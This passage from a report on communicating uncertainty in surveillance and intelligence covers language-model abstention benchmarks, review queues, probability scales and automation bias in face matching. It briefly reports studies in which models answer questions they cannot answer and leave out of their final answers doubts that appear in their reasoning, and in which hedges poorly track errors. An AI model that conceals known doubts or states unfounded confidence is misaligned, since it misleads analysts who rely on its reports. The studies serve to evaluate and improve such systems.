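An analyst may ask a language model whose van appears in a case file that never names the owner. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should have declined. The questions fall into six kinds:

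- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
- the answer is a matter of opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact;
- the wording leaves the intention unclear.

Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't report this in their answers. Instructions on when to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

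Those models are now old. *SAGE-QA* (2026) found that, on questions about a supplied document, leading models answered only 8.5% to 11.3% of the questions they should have declined. Open-weight models, which an agency can run on its own computers, answered 29% to 51% of them before further training and far fewer afterward. An agency that keeps its files in-house for secrecy should budget for that training.

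Frequent abstention does not prove that a model can detect when an answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, the other replaced it with a wrong one, and both allowed the model to abstain. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Astra had the largest rise, to about 74%. If the two versions are equally common, an abstention by Astra raises the probability that the right answer is missing only from 50% to 54%. Some of the abstentions may have been sensible, since abstaining is reasonable on either version when a model cannot determine the answer.

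*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that did not settle a question, in some cases after a confident statement in the assistant's own voice. With that statement present, Google's Gemma declined to answer less often by 32 percentage points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss by 7. An analyst who wants a fresh judgement should therefore start a new conversation if the assistant has already named a suspect.

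Scoring rules can discourage guessing. A test by Artificial Analysis rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A model that refused every question would score zero, the same as one with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so buyers should also check what share of questions a model answers. Developers can also train a model to weigh a stated reward for abstaining, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes.

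### When the review queue overflows

With a fixed cut-off, the number of cases referred for review varies, but the number of people available to review them doesn't. If 100 referrals arrive each hour and the team can review 80, 160 cases are waiting after an eight-hour shift. The imbalance can be much larger on social media. According to figures from 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

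*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes referring a post to a human reviewer when the expected harm of deciding without one exceeds the harm from the added delay, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that didn't account for congestion. The system also refers a few posts mainly to obtain labels, since it learns only from posts that people review.

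In Chow's terms, a long queue raises the cost of a review. If that cost rises from 5 to 10, the range of probabilities worth referring to a reviewer narrows from 5–75% to 10–50%. The system would then alert on cases between 50% and 75% without a check. That may be tolerable when the alert removes a post, which a moderator can restore, but much less so when it leads officers to stop a person. A police force that requires human review of every alert has to accept more misses at busy times or employ more reviewers. Live cameras make the problem worse, because a referral is useless once the person has walked away.

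### Silence that looks like clearance

Calculations of how well people and machines do together usually assume that people handle a declined case as if no machine were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided whether patients with breathing failure needed treatment for each of three conditions. Some clinicians saw all of an AI system's predictions. For others, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the affected conditions:

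| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative, so a plain explanation was not enough. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

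*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reported a better result from an earlier experiment, in which people judging wildlife data became more accurate when they learned that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. That system showed either its whole output or none of it, whereas the clinicians saw verdicts on some conditions next to blanks for others. A surveillance screen that marks some faces and leaves the rest unmarked is closer to the clinicians' display. Designers should at least make "not assessed" look different from "no match" and keep a declined case open until someone records a decision. Neither experiment tested whether a reason code would help.

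### Targets who provoke abstention

Hoods and garbled words can lower a case's score or make the system decline to answer. If nobody reads the queue of declined cases, causing the system to decline works as well as fooling the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) showed that subtler manipulation of the input can also make a learning-to-defer system choose badly, and proposed a more robust version. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts every abstention that an adversary can cause as a loss and trains the classifier to reduce it. This discourages a system from declining over trivial changes, but training can't recover a face hidden by a hood.

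Treating every declined face as suspicious would be a mistake. Suppose that half of the 10 wanted people in the watchlist example cover their faces, and so do 2% of the other 99,990. About 2,005 covered faces then pass the camera, and five of them, or 0.25%, belong to wanted people. That is far below the 5% at which a review is worthwhile. Checking them all would cost about 10,000 units and save at most 500. A second camera where people tend to lower their hoods, such as inside a station entrance, would be a cheaper response.

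## Putting uncertainty into words, numbers and pictures

The person who acts on a classifier's result often hasn't seen the classifier's screen. A sergeant emails a name to another force, or an analyst condenses a week of flagged messages into a paragraph for a minister. Each has to express the uncertainty in words or numbers. Intelligence services have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and their rules are a useful starting point for surveillance alerts.

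### From "serious possibility" to official scales

In 1951 US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people behind the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed tying a few fixed phrases to numbers.

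Official scales now assign numerical ranges to words such as "likely". The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203 from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
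|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

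The two scales differ enough to cause misunderstandings when allies share reports. A British reader who knows the Yardstick would take an American "unlikely" to mean about 30%, when its author may have meant 45%. The British scale also leaves gaps between its terms, so an analyst has to round a calibrated probability of 22% to fit one of them.

Both scales are too coarse at the low end for surveillance, where most probabilities are small. In the earlier watchlist example, a random passer-by has a 0.01% chance of being a target, and someone who triggers a low-grade alert has a 2% chance. The alert has raised the probability two-hundredfold, but both count as a "remote chance" on the Yardstick. A single term can also cover probabilities on both sides of a decision threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, officers should stop someone if the probability is above 17%, but "highly unlikely" includes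 probabilities above and below that figure.

Police alerts mostly fall outside these rules because ICD 203 exempts purely law enforcement information. The sergeant who reported Robert Dillon as a "93% match" had no such scale to follow.

### Probability and confidence in its basis

Intelligence services also separate how likely a claim is from analytic confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Under the UK guidance, analysts rate this confidence high, moderate or low on three grounds, all of which have counterparts in a face match.

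| Ground for the UK rating | What to check for a face match |
|---|---|
| Information base | How sharp the picture is, and how many labelled cases lie behind the probability |
| Analytical rigour | Whether testers used this camera and software version, and whether someone compared the faces independently |
| Complexity and volatility | Whether the lighting, the watchlist or people's behaviour is changing |

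Suppose two cameras each report a match with a 30% probability of being correct. At the first camera, 300 of 1,000 similar matches proved correct, so the true rate probably lies between 27% and 33%. At the second, 3 of 10 did, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. If 30% is still the best estimate for both, an officer who must act immediately should treat the two matches alike. But the second camera's true rate may well be below the 17% threshold for a stop, so labelling more of its matches as correct or incorrect could change what officers should do.

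The word "confidence" causes confusion. Engineers often call a match high-confidence when its score is high, but an intelligence analyst may take that to mean the evidence is strong. ODNI tries to prevent a similar mix-up by forbidding analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also asks them to explain what causes the uncertainty and what new facts would change it.

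The rule has not solved the problem. The National Intelligence University (NIU), a US government college, reviewed the history in a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024. NIU (2024) describes agencies that agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and analysts who appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The confusion goes back to at least 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment.

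NIU points out that the two measures are related, so some combinations make no sense. An analyst can say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but not with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. A classifier can easily produce this second combination, for example by giving a 97% probability to its label for a blurred object unlike anything in its training data. Adding "low confidence" beside the 97% would not fix the problem, so the system should lower the probability or withhold it.

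Readers tend to merge probability and confidence even when writers state them separately. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reported two experiments in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), one of which included 41 intelligence analysts. Lower confidence mainly moved participants' estimates, when it should have widened the range around them. An officer who reads "30%, low confidence" may therefore act as though the probability were 15%. Stating the reason for low confidence, as in "about 30%, based on only ten earlier matches", is probably safer than giving a rating.

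### How readers interpret words and numbers

In a report published in 2020, the NATO research group SAS-114 reviewed how member countries communicate uncertainty. The central difficulty is that readers may not understand the terms on an official scale as the writer intends. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested this with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw charts, without a key, linking 12 people to an insurgent group and estimated how likely each person was to be a member. In one chart, each link was labelled with a term, nearly always one from the Yardstick.

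| Term | Official UK range | Typical (median) reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 60% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 95% |

Five of the seven terms worked well on average, but the other two could cause harm. Readers misunderstood "realistic possibility", as they had Kent's "serious possibility", and the typical reader thought it meant more likely than not. Readers also gave "remote chance" a higher probability than "highly unlikely", with individual estimates for "remote chance" ranging from 5% to 65%. An officer who read it as 30% would think a stop was justified when the writer meant that it almost certainly was not. Participants were not native English speakers, which may explain part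 of this, but Dhami and colleagues cite earlier studies in English-speaking countries where readers also departed from the official meanings.

Publishing a key does not help much if readers have to look it up. In a 2019 online experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 terms. Some participants could open the official table or hover over a term to see its probability range, and others saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Participants who saw them interpreted the terms as officially defined 66% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had no key.

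Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, argue that the measure behind those percentages was too strict. They reanalysed the data with a fairer measure, found much the same pattern and agreed that current methods do not align what analysts mean with what readers understand.

Readers can also misinterpret a range in brackets. The range in "very unlikely (5–20%)" defines the term, whereas the range in "30%, probably between 24% and 36%" gives the margin of error around an estimate. A reader who mistakes the first kind for the second will think that every "very unlikely" judgement rests on the same amount of evidence. The writer should say which kind of range it is.

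The main argument for using words is that they avoid false precision. The UK government explains that numbers can make a judgement look more exact than it is, because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study in which Canadian analysts gave similar reasons. They found it hard to calculate a number for events they knew little about and feared that it would mislead. Words are also easier to produce. *Communicating About Analysis* (Fischhoff, 2011) cites research showing that people prefer to give verbal estimates but to receive numerical ones.

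This argument is much weaker for a calibrated classifier, whose probabilities do come from counting cases. An analyst who turns "8%" into "highly unlikely" replaces a measurement with a choice of words. Words can also imply a recommendation. "It is unlikely that this is the man" and "there is some chance that this is the man" could both describe a 25% probability, but the first discourages a closer look and the second encourages one. The worry about false precision is still valid when nobody has calibrated the system, but "likely match" is then as unfounded as "70%", and the system should report that no probability is available.

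Rounding can limit false precision. "About 30%" is better than "29.7%" when the calibration data cannot distinguish 27% from 33%. For very small probabilities, counts such as "1 in 500" are easier to compare than words such as "remote". Using a count also requires the writer to name the group it refers to, such as alerts from one camera at night.

### Darker and thicker lines

Analysts who study networks of suspects often work from charts, so showing uncertainty in the links themselves would be convenient. The Dutch participants also saw charts in which the links varied in darkness or thickness instead of being labelled with words.

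| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the scale in the usual direction | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is ideal) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Same estimate when a link appeared twice | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest estimate | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |

Sensitivity here is the slope of a line through a participant's estimates. At a slope of 0.80, the estimate rises by 8 points when the intended probability rises by 10. Words did significantly better than thickness on sensitivity and repeatability, but not significantly better than darkness. People disagreed widely with one another in every format, and the differences between formats in how much they disagreed could be due to chance.

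The comparison slightly overstates how well the pictures worked. About one participant in five took darker lines to mean a lower probability, but the researchers did not count this against the format because they had given no instructions. On a real chart, those readers would confuse the strongest links with the weakest. A legend would probably fix that, and might also make the estimates more consistent. The experiment did not test plain numbers, so it cannot show whether a shaded line works better than a line with "30%" printed beside it.

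Shading seems useful for scanning a chart with hundreds of links, where nobody could read every number. A designer could let analysts select a link to see the probability and the number of cases behind it. Before anyone acts on a particular link, they need to see a number that different readers will interpret in the same way, instead of a shade.

### How senior officials treated AI-derived intelligence

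The same questions arise when ministers and senior officials receive assessments that rest partly on a classifier. Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned a study on this from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. It also drew on a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible machine learning classifier.

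The officials scrutinised the AI-derived material much more closely than is usual for other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. A few wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. Those with expertise led the conversation, while others dropped out of parts of it. One participant said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel able to decide.

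An official who distrusts every AI result will reject good ones along with bad ones, which is a different danger from accepting them all. But the exercise is only weak evidence of how officials behave in practice. The participants knew that researchers were watching, and the study describes no comparison group that received the same intelligence without being told about the AI. The exercise also left out operational decisions, so it provides little evidence of how an officer would act with half a minute to respond to an alert.

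### What a single rating loses

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. The analyst starts with details such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. These become two measures (the model's accuracy and its consistency over time), which then become one "statistical confidence" rating. The analyst uses that rating to help choose a Yardstick term and a confidence statement for the final report.

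The purpose is reasonable, since a minister has little time and the analyst remains responsible for understanding the details. But two very different systems can receive the same rating. Suppose each of the following systems screens 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 are threats, and its results don't change from month to month.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
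| Harmless messages flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Flagged messages that are threats | 64% | 83% |
| Unflagged messages that are threats | 1 in 986 | 1 in 199 |

The two systems are equally accurate and consistent. An alert from system B is better evidence of a threat, while a message that system A leaves unflagged is more likely to be harmless. With the same costs as before, system A's errors cost 2,000 a month and system B's cost 5,200. An analyst who received only the rating could not tell which system to prefer, or how much weight to give an alert from either.

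The rating also applies to the system as a whole, so a sharp daytime picture and a blurred nighttime one would get the same rating. And because the rating affects both the likelihood term and the confidence statement, a reader could discount a result twice for the same weakness.

Two figures would serve an analyst better than one rating. When the system raises an alert, the report should give the share of similar alerts that proved right, and when it raises none, the share of real targets that the system misses. The report should also give the number of cases behind each figure. This is compatible with the advice of Hughes and colleagues, who also recommend a layered report with a plain assessment on top and technical information available on request.

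They asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for the Yardstick, to issue guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence, including standard terms and a rule for when to mention AI. The British guidance published eleven months later, in March 2025, does not mention AI, though the government may have issued separate guidance internally.

American policy has gone further on disclosing the use of AI than on conveying uncertainty. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced data, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI findings, and where relevant the systems must allow analysts to meet ICD 203. A watermark is a poor substitute for a probability because it looks the same on a result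 that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time. If officials generally react as those in the British exercise did, the watermark will make them suspicious of both results.

Analysts may also struggle to supply the missing information. Most receive little training in what AI outputs represent, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts.

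### When a language model writes the summary

When a language model summarises flagged messages or explains why one deserves attention, readers naturally take "probably" and "I'm not certain" as signs of doubt, and a plain statement as a sign that there is none. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether such hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

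In that study, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, while the figures imply an error rate of about 44% across all answers. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but its absence was little reassurance, because 40% of unhedged answers were also wrong. An analyst who checked only the hedged statements in a summary would miss most of the errors.

Models also answered questions that didn't specify what they referred to, and only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. An analyst who asks about "the van" in a case file with two vans could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong one.

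Earlier studies had similar results. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than hedge, and reported confidence averaging 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In one study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If this carries over to threat triage, analysts would be least likely to get these explanations when they most need them.

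Length and fluency influence readers too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who read models' standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

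Hedges can also reduce trust in good answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Kim and colleagues reported that participants' own answers became more accurate, but Poelitz and colleagues later summarised the experiment as showing no such gain. Either way, a hedge is useful only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

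That later paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), measured both effects. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI system chose and placed it. For each move, participants, 210 in all, judged whether the system had picked the right piece and whether to accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

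| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

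With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Although a precise description expressed no uncertainty, it helped considerably because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves helped even more, but the researchers placed them using the correct answers, which a working system does not have. When the researchers placed the same hedges according to the model's uncertainty, participants rejected many more right moves and only slightly more wrong ones. On these moves, the model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at separating its successes from its errors.

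The participants were judging recorded puzzle moves made by GPT-4.1, now an old model, so the exact percentages will not carry over to threat messages. The benefit of precise description probably will carry over, because it does not depend on the model detecting its own errors. A triage system that reports "the sender appears to be planning violence" gives an analyst nothing to check. One that quotes the sentence behind the flag, names the sender and links to the messages on either side lets the analyst notice that the "hammer" belongs to a builder. Summaries should also preserve doubts in the source, so that a witness's "maybe a white van" does not become "a white van".

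### One alert, written badly and then well

A camera outside a station flags a passer-by at night. The person resembles Daniel Moss, an invented robbery suspect, and the system shows this:

> HIGH-CONFIDENCE MATCH: 93%. Daniel Moss identified. Wanted for robbery. Officers to respond.

The 93% is a similarity score, which is not the chance that this is Moss. "High-confidence" might describe the score or the evidence, and "identified" presents a lead as a conclusion. A better alert would read:

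An alert could read: "This is a possible sighting of Daniel Moss, who is wanted for robbery. It is not an identification. The probability that this is Moss is about 30%, meaning that about three of every ten alerts like this are right and seven show someone else. This estimate is based on 212 alerts from this camera after dark, from March to August. Officers established who each person was, and 64 alerts were right, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. The face is partly turned, with 40 pixels between the eyes, which is typical of those alerts. The camera and software version are the same, but none of the 212 alerts came in heavy rain, and it is raining heavily now, so the 30% is less certain than usual. Moss has a scar through the left eyebrow. If this person has one, the probability rises to about 95%. If not, it falls to about 2%. The next step is to look for the scar before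 stopping anyone."

The last two probabilities come from Bayes' rule. They assume that an officer would see the scar on the real Moss 95% of the time and a similar one on 2% of strangers. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Seeing the scar multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.02, and seeing none multiplies them by 0.05/0.98. If the system had already used the scar to find the match, these calculations would count the same evidence twice, and the probability should change less.

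The Yardstick term for 30% is "unlikely", and an officer who received only that word might reasonably ignore the alert. But with the costs used earlier, ignoring it has the highest expected cost, at 30, compared with 14 for stopping the person immediately and 5 for doing a reliable check first.

An officer following a suspect through a crowd can't read all of this. The officer's phone should show the first two entries, the scar and the next step, with the rest one tap away and stored in the record for whoever reviews the stop. If nobody has tested the camera after dark, the second entry should read "no reliable probability for this camera at night" instead of giving a figure from the daytime tests.

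## Whether analysts over-trust confident outputs

An officer who receives the alert about Daniel Moss might stop the wrong man because the system named him, without looking properly for the scar. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The officer might also let the real Moss walk past because the last few alerts were wrong. This is unwarranted dismissal, which researchers also call disuse or under-reliance. In several experiments, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, although debate about police software focuses on automation bias.

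### Telling the two mistakes apart

Agreement with the machine isn't by itself evidence of over-trust, since an analyst who accepts a correct match has made the right decision. To detect over-trust or under-trust, experimenters need to know the right answer, the machine's advice and what the person would have decided alone. They can learn what the person would have decided by asking for an answer before showing the advice, or estimate it by comparing people who get advice with people who don't. The machine also has to be wrong in some cases, because otherwise no one can make an error by following it.

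In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone and then again with an AI system's suggestion, which was right 77.5% of the time.

| AI's suggestion | First answer | Number of answers | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 203 | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 283 | 19 | 264 |
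| Right | Right | 1,193 | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 481 | 200 | 281 |

The top row shows automation bias. After a wrong suggestion, people changed 46% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Some of that is ordinary wavering, but only 5% of correct answers became wrong when the AI agreed with them. The bottom row shows people dismissing correct suggestions: 58% of wrong answers stayed wrong even though the correct one was on the screen. Chen and colleagues stress over-reliance, yet dismissal left three times as many answers wrong as over-reliance did. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, well short of the 77.5% participants would have reached by copying the AI every time.

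Which mistake matters more in surveillance depends on how much harm each does and how often each can happen. With the figures used earlier, wrongly dismissing a true alert does more harm than a false stop (100 versus 20), but it can happen only on the few alerts that are true.

### Scores and ranks on a candidate list

Randomly assigned confidence scores can change how alike two faces look to the person comparing them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recruited 156 adults in the United States online to act as facial examiners. They excluded seven who had guessed the study's purpose and analysed the answers of the other 149. Participants compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three faces that software had supposedly found, none of which was the robber's. The researchers had randomly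 assigned the three faces "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those picked as the robber |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants saw more likeness in the face with the higher score, but they were no more likely to accuse that person. About three-quarters of them accused someone, and every accusation was wrong.

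Scores could still affect decisions despite the even split. Only 110 people picked a face, so the true share for the top score could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. All three scores were also high, and a contrast between 98 and 40 might have had more effect. Many participants seem to have paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when sorting six statements about what they had seen into true and false.

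Biographical details did affect which face people chose. In a second task, the same people judged three other faces, and the researchers randomly described one man as having similar convictions, one as having been in prison when the robbery happened and one as a former coastguard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions and 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison and so could not have done it. A criminal record may be more persuasive than a number. However, the men in this task were Black and those in the first were white, while most participants were white, so the results may differ between tasks because people find faces of another race harder to compare. Either way, the result is a concern for searches of custody photographs, where every candidate has some history with the police.

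Fingerprint examiners have shown a stronger effect in their real work. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues added 3,680 altered search results to the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each result was a list of prints that software had ranked by similarity to a print from a case, and the researchers varied where the true match appeared. As Stewart and Kukucka recount, examiners spent more time on the top print and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They made false identifications even when the right print was further down the same list.

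Rank influenced the decisions of trained staff, but scores did not measurably influence those of volunteers. The length of the lists may explain part of this difference. It is easy to check all of three faces, but an examiner with a long list may stop at the first print that seems good enough, in which case the order determines which prints get a careful look. Police face searches can return up to 200 candidates, so the fingerprint result is the better guide to them.

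### A verdict lowers the standard for a match

Many systems show a verdict rather than a score. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how a verdict affects the person who checks it. The study recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding people who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label for half of those volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were right half the time.

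To analyse the answers, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they call the same. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

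sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A lower *c* means that a person demands less resemblance before calling two pictures a match.

| Label | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

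The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the criterion clearly moved between the two labels. People apparently looked at the faces as carefully as before but accepted weaker evidence for whatever the label said. The average shift was a modest 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, but that should have reduced sensitivity.

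Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% because half the pairs were true matches and the changes in the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. They would not in the watchlist example, where only 9 of 109 alerts are right. At the rates in the table, a reviewer who saw no label would confirm about six of the nine targets and 19 of the 100 innocent people. A reviewer who saw "same person" would confirm 25 of the innocent people and hardly any more targets. The rates for real alerts will differ, but a small shift in the criterion matters far more when most alerts are false.

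The label had almost exactly the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers. Some of what researchers call automation bias is therefore deference to any earlier verdict. The officer who investigated Robert Dillon received the word "match" from a sergeant, and removing the software's score from the email would not have removed that word's influence.

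### Overruling a machine that is usually right

People who accept too many of a machine's errors can also overrule too many of its correct verdicts. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) showed this in five experiments with British volunteers. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with a verdict from simulated software. The researchers took the verdicts from a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly, then reversed some of them. In most of the experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs nearest the network's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to err. They told participants to correct any verdict that seemed wrong.

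| Software's accuracy | Variation | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | People knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | People did not know its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |
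| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Good software helped every group, but no group did as well as the software alone. In the first row, people made about 14 errors in 84 pairs. They would have made two if they had copied every verdict from the software. They had read beforehand exactly how accurate it was.

The same people also made errors by following it. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on pairs that showed one person and by 15 points on pairs that showed two, though these figures rest on only four pairs. In the last experiment, wrong verdicts reduced accuracy even on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly on their own. That should worry an agency that keeps officers in the loop to catch obvious mistakes.

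The results for the poor software are more encouraging. It was wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing, but it did not make people significantly less accurate, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they must have judged the software's quality by comparing its output with what they saw. This would probably not help with software that is usually right and fails only on blurred night images.

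### A score compared with a bare verdict

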